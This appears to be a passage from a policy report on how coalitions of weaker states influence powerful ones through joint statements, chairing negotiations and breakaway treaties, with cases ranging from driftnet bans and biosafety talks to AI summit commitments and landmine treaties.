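Later that month, 21 countries and territories adopted their convention in Wellington. *Letter dated 28 November 1989 from the Permanent Representative of New Zealand* (Hercus, 1989) brought the conference's communiqué to the UN, where Japan and the United States were backing rival draft resolutions on driftnets. In December the United Nations General Assembly (1989) took note of both Pacific texts. It recommended an end to driftnet fishing in the South Pacific by 1 July 1991 and a moratorium in the rest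 of the world a year later, with exceptions where the countries concerned could agree on effective conservation measures. Japan accepted the resolution and then stopped driftnet fishing in the South Pacific a year early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Suspend Drift-Net Fishing in ‘90-’91 Season*.

The separate, earlier deadline for the South Pacific is the best evidence of the islands' influence. It matched what they had asked for, and Japan met it ahead of time. But Japan also had the least to lose there, so this may have been the only concession the islands could have won.

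It took American power to end the North Pacific driftnet fishery. American fishermen believed that boats supposedly fishing for squid there were catching their salmon. In November 1991 Japan agreed to stop all driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992, although its fishing industry estimated the cost at $770 million a year. *Japan Fishing Industry to Halt Use of Drift Nets*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a Washington source who said the decision followed "intensive pressure" from the US secretaries of state and commerce. The head of a Japanese driftnet association complained that his government had switched sides.

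The General Assembly then set the end of 1992 as the deadline for a global moratorium. Congress backed the moratorium with the *High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act* (1992), under which offending countries could lose access to American ports and markets. When he signed the act, President Bush described the UN moratorium as consistent with American commitments under the Wellington Convention. Japan has not resumed large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas, so the change has lasted. The islands had obtained a regional ban with rules that a larger power could endorse, but the United States had its own reasons for pursuing the global ban.

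### The New Agenda Coalition

Nuclear weapons are a shared risk, and no group of states has a special grievance like the one the Pacific islands had. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China must negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In June 1998, a month after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the foreign ministers of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden issued a joint declaration calling for a "new agenda". They asked the nuclear-armed states to commit unequivocally to eliminating their arsenals and to begin practical steps at once.

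NATO's nuclear members lobbied against the group. Slovenia, which hoped to join the alliance, dropped out within months. Even so, when the other seven put a resolution to the General Assembly that year, most of NATO's non-nuclear members abstained instead of voting against it.

Members of the treaty review it every five years and normally adopt a final document by consensus. At the 2000 review, the New Agenda Coalition negotiated directly with the five nuclear powers and obtained almost the words it had asked for, an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. The final document also contained thirteen practical steps, including bringing the treaty banning nuclear tests into force and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an agreement between Washington and Moscow to limit missile defences.

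The consensus rule probably helped the coalition here. The five wanted a successful review, especially the United States, whose Senate had rejected the test ban treaty the previous October. Seven states with wide support could have prevented that success. But the five only had to agree to a text that set no deadline for elimination and no penalty for delay.

Several of the promises were not kept. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the test ban treaty has never entered into force. The 2005 review ended without agreement on a substantive document, partly because the Bush administration would not reaffirm what its predecessor had accepted. The members restated the undertaking in 2010, but the 2015 and 2022 reviews again ended without consensus.

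The considerable fall in the number of nuclear warheads since 2000 is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because the number was already falling. It dropped by about half between the mid-1980s and 1998, as the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow cut their stockpiles. The coalition's clearest achievement was to set a standard that other states could cite when the nuclear powers fell short. Some of its members later helped negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

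### Greenland in 2026

In the Greenland crisis, the joint statements came from much stronger states. At the start of 2026, US President Donald Trump was insisting that the United States must acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 56,000 people, and had not ruled out force. On 6 January, the leaders of France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Britain and Denmark declared that only Denmark and Greenland could decide matters concerning them.

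Trump did not change course. Before talks with Danish and Greenlandic ministers on 14 January, he wrote that anything less than American ownership was "unacceptable", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 17 January he threatened tariffs on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which had sent military personnel to Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10% in February, rise to 25% in June and stay in place until the United States had a deal to buy the island. The next day the eight countries issued their own statement, backing Denmark and Greenland and warning that the tariffs risked a "dangerous downward spiral". On 21 January, at Davos, Trump ruled out using force and, after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, withdrew the tariff threat.

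An escalation therefore followed the first statement, and a retreat came three days after the second. In those three days, European Union governments also discussed imposing tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and using the Union's instrument against economic coercion, which lets it restrict trade in services and access to public contracts. On 20 January, the first day of American trading after the threat, US share prices fell by about 2%. Investors' losses and European retaliation would both have hurt the United States in a way that a statement could not.

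Rutte's part is harder to judge. He had kept his distance from the dispute a week earlier. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* points out that he had little or no power over the issues, and he could not have given Greenland away. Politis' *Trump Backs Off Tariffs, Announces Greenland–Arctic Deal* reports that, according to a NATO spokesperson, Rutte had proposed no compromise on sovereignty. He could offer Trump a way to retreat without admitting defeat, through a framework for Arctic security that Trump could announce as a success before the terms were settled. Rutte told reporters that Denmark, Greenland and the United States would negotiate those terms, according to ArcticToday's *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal*.

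Trump credited the framework, but a president has every reason to deny that markets or foreign threats moved him. Most plausibly, he retreated because of the prospect of economic damage, and Rutte gave him an easy way to do it. The second statement may have contributed by showing that the eight would stay united, which would have raised p, the chance in the bargaining test that Europe would retaliate together. That effect depended on Europe having the means to retaliate.

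The three governments signed a security agreement on 22 September. According to CBS News' *Trump signs Greenland deal giving U.S. broad military authority on the island*, it reaffirms Greenland's sovereignty within the Danish kingdom. It also lets the United States expand its existing base and open two more, and bars countries outside NATO from setting up bases unless all three parties agree. Greenland will screen investment from outside NATO and the EU more strictly. The agreement has no expiry date and would remain in force if Greenland became independent. Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said it respected the kingdom's territorial integrity, while Trump told the UN it gave the United States "permanent control over security".

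How much Denmark and Greenland conceded depends on what the United States could do before. A 1951 defence agreement let it build and run military facilities in Greenland. Mikkel Runge Olesen of the Danish Institute for International Studies told Fortune (2026) in January that the United States could achieve almost any security goal under that agreement. If he is right, the new bases matter less than the permanent terms and the restrictions on outside countries. Trump gave up ownership, at least for now, and got most of the military access he could have used ownership to get. The change in his conduct is real but less than three months old. AP reported in *Trump Signs US-Denmark-Greenland Agreement to Bolster Arctic Security after Prolonged Tensions* that he did not answer when reporters asked whether he had ruled out acquisition.

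### What separated changed conduct from words

A precise demand helps because everyone can see whether the powerful actor has met it. The 30% club had a number and a date, and the Pacific islands wanted the nets out of their region. But precise demands have also failed. Britain turned down the 30% target because it was precise, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even though the 2000 document had singled it out.

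How much each government had to give up explains the outcomes better. Japan could give up a few dozen boats in the South Pacific and keep hundreds in the north. Britain's emissions were falling anyway, and the United States could abandon its claim to Greenland and still expand its bases there. The New Agenda Coalition asked five governments to give up weapons they regarded as essential to their security, and a promise to do so one day required much less of them.

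Joint statements were also more effective when a party with leverage over the target took up the demand. The European Community could bind Britain, the United States could close its market to Japanese fish, and European governments could tax American exports. No outside power had comparable leverage over the five nuclear states. In the acid rain and driftnet cases, the powerful backer also had its own reasons to act. West Germany wanted its competitors to bear the same pollution costs as its own industry, and the United States wanted to protect its salmon.

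Joint statements probably work less often than these four cases suggest, because the cases are well known. Even in the successes, the coalitions' influence is easier to trace in the terms of a settlement than in the decision to settle. The club's 30% became the Helsinki target, and the UN resolution set a separate deadline for the islands' regional demand. The September agreement reaffirmed Danish and Greenlandic sovereignty, as the January statements had insisted, but Denmark would have insisted on that anyway.

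## What can a state achieve by holding the chair?

Joint statements most clearly influenced the wording of later settlements. A state that chairs the talks can write that wording itself, or at least the first draft. Many forums rotate the chairmanship, so weak states also get a turn.

### Why negotiations have chairs

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that governments that guard their authority closely still let one participant run the meeting because large negotiations tend to break down in a few predictable ways, which a chair can prevent. One problem is the agenda. Governments may put forward more proposals than they have time to discuss. If the issue has several sides, such as trade and the environment, every proposal may also lose to some other proposal, so the talks never settle on one. Governments therefore let the chair decide what they discuss,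 in what order and for how long, which Tallberg calls agenda management.

Governments also hide what they would settle for, because a government that reveals its limit invites the others to push it there. If they all exaggerate, the talks can fail even when there is a deal they would all have accepted. The remedy is brokerage, in which each government tells the chair in confidence what it would accept, and the chair then drafts a single text. The chair's other function is to represent the group in talks with an outsider, such as another organisation or a country that wants to join, because the governments cannot bargain as a body.

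Chairing gives a state private information and control of procedure. The chair knows more about each government's negotiating limits than the governments know about one another, and often has a secretariat to supply expertise. The chair also calls the meetings, chooses their format and sums up what has been agreed. Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages to help the group find agreements that leave everyone better off, and then to steer it towards the one they like best.

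How far a chair can steer the outcome depends on the decision rule. Suppose five governments are negotiating a cut in some pollutant, and each would rather accept any cut up to its own limit than have no agreement. Their limits are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Under a consensus rule, only cuts of up to 10% can pass. A chair that wants a deep cut, and has privately learned the most reluctant government's limit, will propose 10%. A chair that wants a shallow cut might propose 2%. Either proposal could pass, so it matters who holds the chair, but no chair can get 11%. If three votes out of five are enough, a chair that wants a deep cut can get 40%.

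When decisions require consensus and the most reluctant member is the powerful actor itself, the chair can achieve only what that actor will accept. Some states that wanted weapons treaties moved the talks to forums that allowed votes, which gave their chairs more freedom to pursue terms that reluctant members opposed.

How governments choose the chair also affects what it can achieve. Tallberg argues that they tolerate a self-interested chair under rotation because their own turn will come and each term is short. When they elect a chair, they tend to choose a state with moderate or weak views on the subject and watch it more closely. A rotating chair is therefore freer to pursue its own interests, but its successor can drop whatever it started.

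Tallberg's article is purely theoretical. His evidence, published elsewhere, comes mainly from the European Union, where he argues that agreements often favour the government holding the presidency. EU members bargain with one another constantly, so they have more reason than most states to tolerate this. Tallberg also describes a rival account in which a chair's influence depends on legitimacy, which a chair loses by seeming partial.

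Some later research favours the rival account. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, conclude from global climate talks that negotiators let a chair mediate only when they trust the chair to be competent and to act in everyone's interest. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied UN chairs, find that a chair's influence depends on outside political support as well as on the mandate and the voting rules. The disagreement matters to affected states because, on Tallberg's account, a grievance gives the chair a reason to use the office, but if trust matters most, the same grievance makes other governments suspicious of the chair's proposals.

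### Juan Mayr and the biosafety talks

In 1996 governments began negotiating rules for trade in living genetically modified organisms, under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. Most developing countries wanted the right to refuse shipments. The Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) exported much of the world's modified seed and grain and wanted few restrictions. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. According to the Third World Network, which campaigned for strict rules, the exporters had rejected even a European offer to put off the question of grain until the agreement took effect.

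The governments suspended the meeting instead of closing it. Its president, the Colombian environment minister Juan Mayr, spent the next eleven months changing how they negotiated, as Chee describes in *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'*. More than 100 developing countries had been sharing one spokesperson. Mayr gave them four, while the Miami Group had two. When the talks resumed in Vienna in September, delegates sat with their negotiating group instead of in alphabetical order, and spokespersons drew coloured balls from a bag to decide who spoke first. Mayr opened the smaller drafting groups to all governments. He also set aside two days for each group to meet on its own, which the developing countries had never been able to do between sessions.

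He also took charge of the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) records that he circulated suggested wording, sorted the remaining disputes into three clusters and postponed the argument over precaution until the core issues were settled. Negotiators from Switzerland, Canada and Cameroon chaired the drafting groups, so Canada, one of the exporters, ran part of the process.

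Both accounts of a chair's influence fit Mayr's case. He used all the powers that Tallberg lists, but he used most of them openly. Chee, who sided with the developing countries, called him impartial, and the exporters kept negotiating under him.

More than 130 governments took part in the final session in Montreal, which adopted the Cartagena Protocol early on 29 January 2000. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Cosbey and Burgiel, 2000) sets out the protocol's terms.

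| Issue | What the exporters accepted | What they kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | Shipping documents must state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms | Exporters need no advance consent under the protocol, and detailed labelling rules could wait two years |
| Precaution | An importer may refuse a shipment without scientific certainty of harm | The World Trade Organization's stricter rules still apply |
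| Relation to trade law | The protocol is not subordinate to other agreements | It does not change rights under those agreements either |
| Liability for damage | Members will start work on rules | The protocol contains no rules yet |

Advance consent was the protocol's central requirement, but it excluded grain and so covered only a small share of the trade. Mayr was also not responsible for everything in the middle column, because the exporters had already agreed at Cartagena that the protocol would cover grain in some form.

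Other pressures grew between the two meetings. In late 1999 the World Trade Organization's ministerial conference in Seattle failed amid large protests, and Cosbey and Burgiel think no important government then wanted to be seen wrecking an environmental treaty for the sake of trade. European voters were angry about food scandals, and EU members were already blocking approvals of some modified crops. Chee credits public pressure for the final agreement and says the new procedures greatly helped. This seems right, and Mayr's changes probably explain why the pressure led to a text instead of a second collapse better than they explain what the text said.

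The exporters' later conduct was less encouraging. The protocol took effect in 2003, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia never joined. That year the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays in approving modified crops at the World Trade Organization. Cosbey and Burgiel had expected a trade panel to find it very difficult to ignore the protocol's wording. But in 2006 the panel declined to take the protocol into account because the complainants were not parties to it, and ruled largely in their favour.

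### South Africa's G20 presidency

The G20, a forum of large economies, also works by consensus. South Africa chaired it in 2025 and wanted to focus on poor countries' debts and on climate disasters. The Trump administration objected to the agenda, repeated false claims that South Africa was persecuting its white minority, and boycotted the November summit in Johannesburg. It also pressed South Africa to issue only a statement in South Africa's own name. Instead, President Cyril Ramaphosa had the leaders adopt a 122-point declaration at the start of the summit, although such texts normally come at the end. CBS News' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite U.S. boycott and opposition* (2025) notes that Argentina, whose president had also stayed away, did not endorse it.

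South Africa got around the G20's consensus rule by not counting the United States, which had stayed away. Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) reported that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued that the absence of an invited member could not paralyse the forum. In the example of the five governments, if the most reluctant one stays away, the others can agree to a cut of 30% instead of 10%. The declaration included language on climate change that the United States had opposed, but it did not commit the United States to act, because the United States had not agreed to it.

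The chair then passed to the United States. Ramaphosa refused to hand it over to a junior embassy official, and within days Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. TRT World's *Trump bars South Africa from 2026 G20 summit in Miami* (2025) gives the refused handover as one of his reasons, along with the alleged abuse of white farmers. South Africa did not ask other members to boycott the summit. According to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026), the American presidency replaced most of South Africa's agenda with deregulation, energy supply and AI. Its invitation list for the summit on 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, which is not a member. In October, Germany's chancellor called for South Africa to be invited. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that South Africa's ambassador in Washington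 replied that his country had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next chair.

Washington also gave notice on 2 November that it would end South Africa's duty-free access under the African Growth and Opportunity Act from January 2027. South African exports under that programme were worth $1.7 billion in 2025, down from about $4 billion a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Trump Trade Axe Hangs Over South African Exporters* (2026). National Law Review's *South Africa and Rwanda to Lose AGOA Duty-Free Benefits Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) lists the official grounds as trade barriers, corruption and threats to American security, rather than the declaration. The United States had also expelled South Africa's ambassador and imposed tariffs of 30% before the summit, according to Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025). The exclusion from Miami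 is the penalty most plausibly linked to how South Africa used the chair.

### Japan's G7 presidency and the Hiroshima code

AI companies are not members of the forum, but their home state often is, and it can object on their behalf when the chair wants something from them.

Japan held the presidency of the Group of Seven in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The group's leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process in May, and in October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing models for risks before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, and protecting them from theft. The White House had obtained similar promises from seven American companies in July, so Japan was asking the United States to endorse internationally what it had already sought at home. Under Tallberg's theory, we would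 expect this from a chair that needs consensus in a group that includes the companies' home state.

The White House promises also give some idea of how well companies keep such pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies that eventually made them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged about 74%, and the other ten about 41%. The forum's members include the biggest developers, which have larger safety teams and get more scrutiny, so membership itself may explain little of the difference.

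The Hiroshima code began without any way to check who was following it. The OECD, a standing body of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting scheme in February 2025, more than a year after Japan's term ended. Companies answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. About twenty organisations had reported by that spring, many of them Japanese. A rotating chair's projects usually lapse when its term ends, but the OECD's secretariat kept this one going. Even so, it is hard to point to a model that a company changed or withheld because of the code.

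### The AI summits

The host of an AI summit has more freedom than the president of the G7. The summits have no fixed membership, voting rule or secretariat, so each host chooses the guests and the subject.

| Summit | Host | Governments' text | What companies promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the United States and China | To work with governments on testing new models |
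| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration | To publish safety frameworks and respect their limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 countries and organisations signed, but not the United States or Britain | No comparable safety commitment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries signed, including the United States and China | To share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

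Britain used its freedom as chair skilfully at Bletchley. It invited China to join the general declaration but discussed testing with a smaller group of allied governments and the companies. It then published the outcome of those talks as a chair's statement, which did not need China's consent. Before the summit, a British minister had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and several did so within weeks. In late 2024, British and American government institutes published their first joint tests of unreleased models, from Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving the institutes access was a change in the companies' conduct, although they could still decide which models to share and when.

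Later hosts used the same freedom to change the agenda. France put more weight on investment and public-interest AI, and India on economic development. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration contained few demands on US companies.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments?

The most specific promises came from Seoul. Before the Paris summit, each company was to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main terms. The companies would define the level of risk they considered intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached it. If they could not bring the risk below that level, they would not develop or deploy the model.

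METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which describes the situation as of December 2025, can be used to count how many did so. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Stage | Number of companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed at the summit | 16 |
| Signed by December 2025 | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
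| Framework gives conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Framework gives conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Framework does all three | 6 |

The last row comes from comparing METR's lists. The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The eight signatories that published nothing include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

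The published frameworks were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

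The benchmark is demanding for a new industry, and the scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. But a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so low industry standards do not fully excuse the results.

Compliance is harder to judge because the promises are vague. In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

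### Would the companies have published anyway?

The Seoul summit cannot explain three of the twelve frameworks, because they were published before it. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. These dates show that the idea came from METR and the companies, not from the chair.

The timing of the others suggests that the deadline prompted them to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published in early February 2025, as the Paris summit was about to open. xAI issued only a draft, promised to revise it within three months, and took about six. Some might have published eventually without Seoul, because California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and the EU was drafting its own rules. But neither explains why six companies published within the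 same few days. The timing is good evidence that a chair can change what AI companies do, at least when it asks only for a document.

California and the EU have since turned the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it mainly affects companies that had already published frameworks. For them, it added a penalty for breaking their commitments, which also gives them a reason to word those commitments vaguely. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI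 replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply.

The EU's rules deal with this better. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. Companies can comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk. The regulator therefore has a say in what the framework contains. The code puts less emphasis on publication, so outsiders may learn less from it than from California's law.

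Neither law prevents a company from weakening its safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise not to train a more dangerous model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing would do little good if its competitors carried on. California requires companies to publish and justify such changes, which at least makes them visible. But the promise to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic, whose framework had scored highest, was no longer willing to make it unconditionally.

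### The chairs ahead

Britain takes over the G20 after the Miami summit. South Africa expects to return under the British presidency, and the African Union has said it will work with Britain to prevent another exclusion. Using the chair to bind AI companies would be much harder. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, so a consensus text could not go beyond what those two governments would accept. Britain could follow South Africa's example and proceed without an absent member, but an AI declaration without the United States would leave out the home state of the companies most important to cover. The G7 would not be an easy alternative, because the United States will chair it in 2027.

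Switzerland, which is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, will have more freedom. It has no developer as large as the leading American ones, and it helped start the group of countries that looked for compromises in the biosafety talks. It can also choose its guests and publish a chair's summary without anyone's consent. A state can also proceed without a reluctant government by gathering willing states and companies, as France did in November 2026 for its Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the United States did not sign.

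The record of the Seoul commitments suggests that Switzerland should ask companies for something specific, due before the delegates arrive. It could begin with the eight companies that had still published nothing by the end of 2025. A demand that companies hold back a dangerous model would be much more valuable, but the need to act on it could arise at any time, perhaps long after Switzerland had given up the chair.

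## What happens when a few states leave a blocked forum and write their own treaty?

Since 1996, groups of governments that wanted stronger rules on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons have taken negotiations outside consensus forums and written their own treaties. Each treaty was much stronger than the old forum would have allowed. It is less clear whether the powerful states that refused to sign then behaved any differently.

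### The 1996 mine rules

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns both began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The rules are in five protocols, each covering a type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state can join some protocols and not others. The convention now has 128 members, which decide by consensus and hold a review conference about every five years.

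In the early 1990s, according to estimates widely cited at the time, mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month, mostly civilians in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. CCW members met in Vienna in 1995 to strengthen the mine protocol but failed to agree, and adopted a new text in Geneva in May 1996. By then about forty governments wanted a complete ban, but the text also needed the consent of Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which relied on mines to defend long borders.

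The amended protocol therefore let armies keep using anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. Mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a set time, and long-lived mines had to stay inside marked and guarded areas. Governments could delay some of the most expensive requirements for nine years. The protocol improved on the old one, for instance by covering civil wars, but it did not limit how many mines an army could lay.

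### The Ottawa process

During the Geneva talks, governments that wanted a ban had begun meeting separately with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private organisations. Canada offered to host a larger meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. Governments that endorsed its declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully, and others could only observe. Fifty endorsed it. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone to come back by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. He had not consulted most of the governments in the room, and some of Canada's allies were furious.

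A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa then divided the work. Austria wrote the draft. Belgium hosted a conference in June 1997 where nearly a hundred governments committed to signing the treaty in December, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. Few of these countries had mines on their own land, so most were not affected states in the strict sense. Heavily mined countries such as Mozambique and Cambodia gave the campaign much of its moral authority.

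The United States first tried to move the landmine issue to the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva that included Russia and China and also worked by consensus. Its members could not agree to start negotiating, and in August the United States decided to join the talks in Norway. It asked for permission to keep using mines in South Korea and for an exemption for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime.

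Under the CCW's rules, those demands would probably have ended up in the text. In Oslo, two-thirds of the participants could adopt the treaty over objections, and the South African chair, Jacob Selebi, did not let the talks drag on. Other governments feared that an exception for Korea would encourage every country with a dangerous border to ask for one. They gave the Americans an extra day to find support, and on 17 September the United States withdrew its proposals. The conference adopted a complete ban on use, production, transfer and stockpiling the next day, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa in December.

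Refusing an exception for Korea may have lost the chance to bind the United States to most of the treaty's rules. The ban as adopted placed no obligations on the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and then act like mines. Israel's use of them in Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets. When states at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that November could not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced that it would hold its own talks. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Peru and the Holy See led the process. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted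 the text in Dublin.

This time the United States stayed away and worked through its allies, who obtained a clause that lets treaty members fight alongside non-members that use cluster munitions. The core group therefore conceded more than its predecessors had in 1997, but it also gained more from American allies. Britain arrived in Dublin wanting to keep some of its cluster munitions and gave them all up during the conference.

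In 2011 the United States returned to the CCW with a weaker proposal that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Russia, China and India were willing to accept it. About fifty governments, most of which had signed or joined the new treaty, refused because it would have given newer cluster munitions legal approval. The CCW decides by consensus, so their refusal blocked the proposal and protected the stronger ban.

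The states that wanted to ban nuclear weapons had a majority in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, so they did not need to set up their own forum. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations, and in July 2017 the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined since. This coalition therefore used a standing body, while the other two treaties came from ad hoc coalitions that had left one.

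### What the powerful outsiders did

| Conduct of powerful states outside the treaty | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The United States last used them on a large scale in 1991; Russia has laid huge numbers in Ukraine | The United States last used them on a large scale in 2003; Russia has used them throughout its war in Ukraine | None since 1945 |
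| Production | The United States stopped in 1997; Russia, India and Pakistan did not | The last American manufacturer stopped in 2016; Russia and China did not | All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals |
| Transfers | Open trade almost ended, but the United States sent mines to Ukraine from late 2024 | US law has restricted exports since 2007, but the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine from 2023 | Russia says that it moved warheads to Belarus in 2023 |
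| Stockpiles | Estimates for all outsiders fell from about 160 million in 1999 to under 50 million | The United States still had millions when it began supplying Ukraine | China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017 |

Some of the change in the mine column, which looks like the coalition's best result, came before the treaty. American forces last used mines in quantity six years before it, and Congress suspended exports in 1992, four years before Axworthy's invitation. Campaigners had pressed for the export law, so public pressure may well have mattered, but the treaty cannot have caused that law. Much of the fall in stockpiles also comes from a new and far lower figure for China, which may reflect an earlier overestimate as well as the destruction of mines.

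The evidence is better for cluster munitions. Textron, the last American company to make them, announced in August 2016 that it would stop. It had depended on foreign customers, and it told investors that the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which was dropping Textron's bombs on Yemen. The treaty had no legal force in the United States, but it had helped make the weapon disreputable. Several member states had also forbidden their banks and pension funds to invest in companies that made it.

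Investors also influenced companies in two other countries outside the treaty. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made mines or cluster munitions. South Korea's Hanwha, which many European funds had excluded, separated its cluster munition business from the group in 2020. The factory kept operating under another owner, so South Korea's supply did not change.

None of this restrained the United States once it had a strong reason to supply cluster shells. In July 2023 President Biden approved them for Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells, and at least seven deliveries followed. Some passed through Germany, a member of the treaty. Several other members, including Britain and Canada, repeated their opposition to the weapon, but none punished the United States. The end of production has not proved permanent either, since the Pentagon ordered new cluster shells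 from an Israeli state-owned company in 2025.

American mine policy has changed with almost every president. Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Trump removed the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's policy, including the geographic limit, and ordered officials to write a new one. On the four-step scale, the United States reached the step of changed conduct, but it never made the change binding on the next administration.

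### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Treaty members can also withdraw. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. That month the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended that their countries leave the mine ban. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to produce mines.

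Ukraine also belongs to the mine ban treaty. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

About 160 countries remain in the mine ban, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But the five that left were among the members most likely to want mines for their own defence. Because they left when they felt threatened, the ban constrained them less than it appeared to when they joined.

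### Stigma or self-selection?

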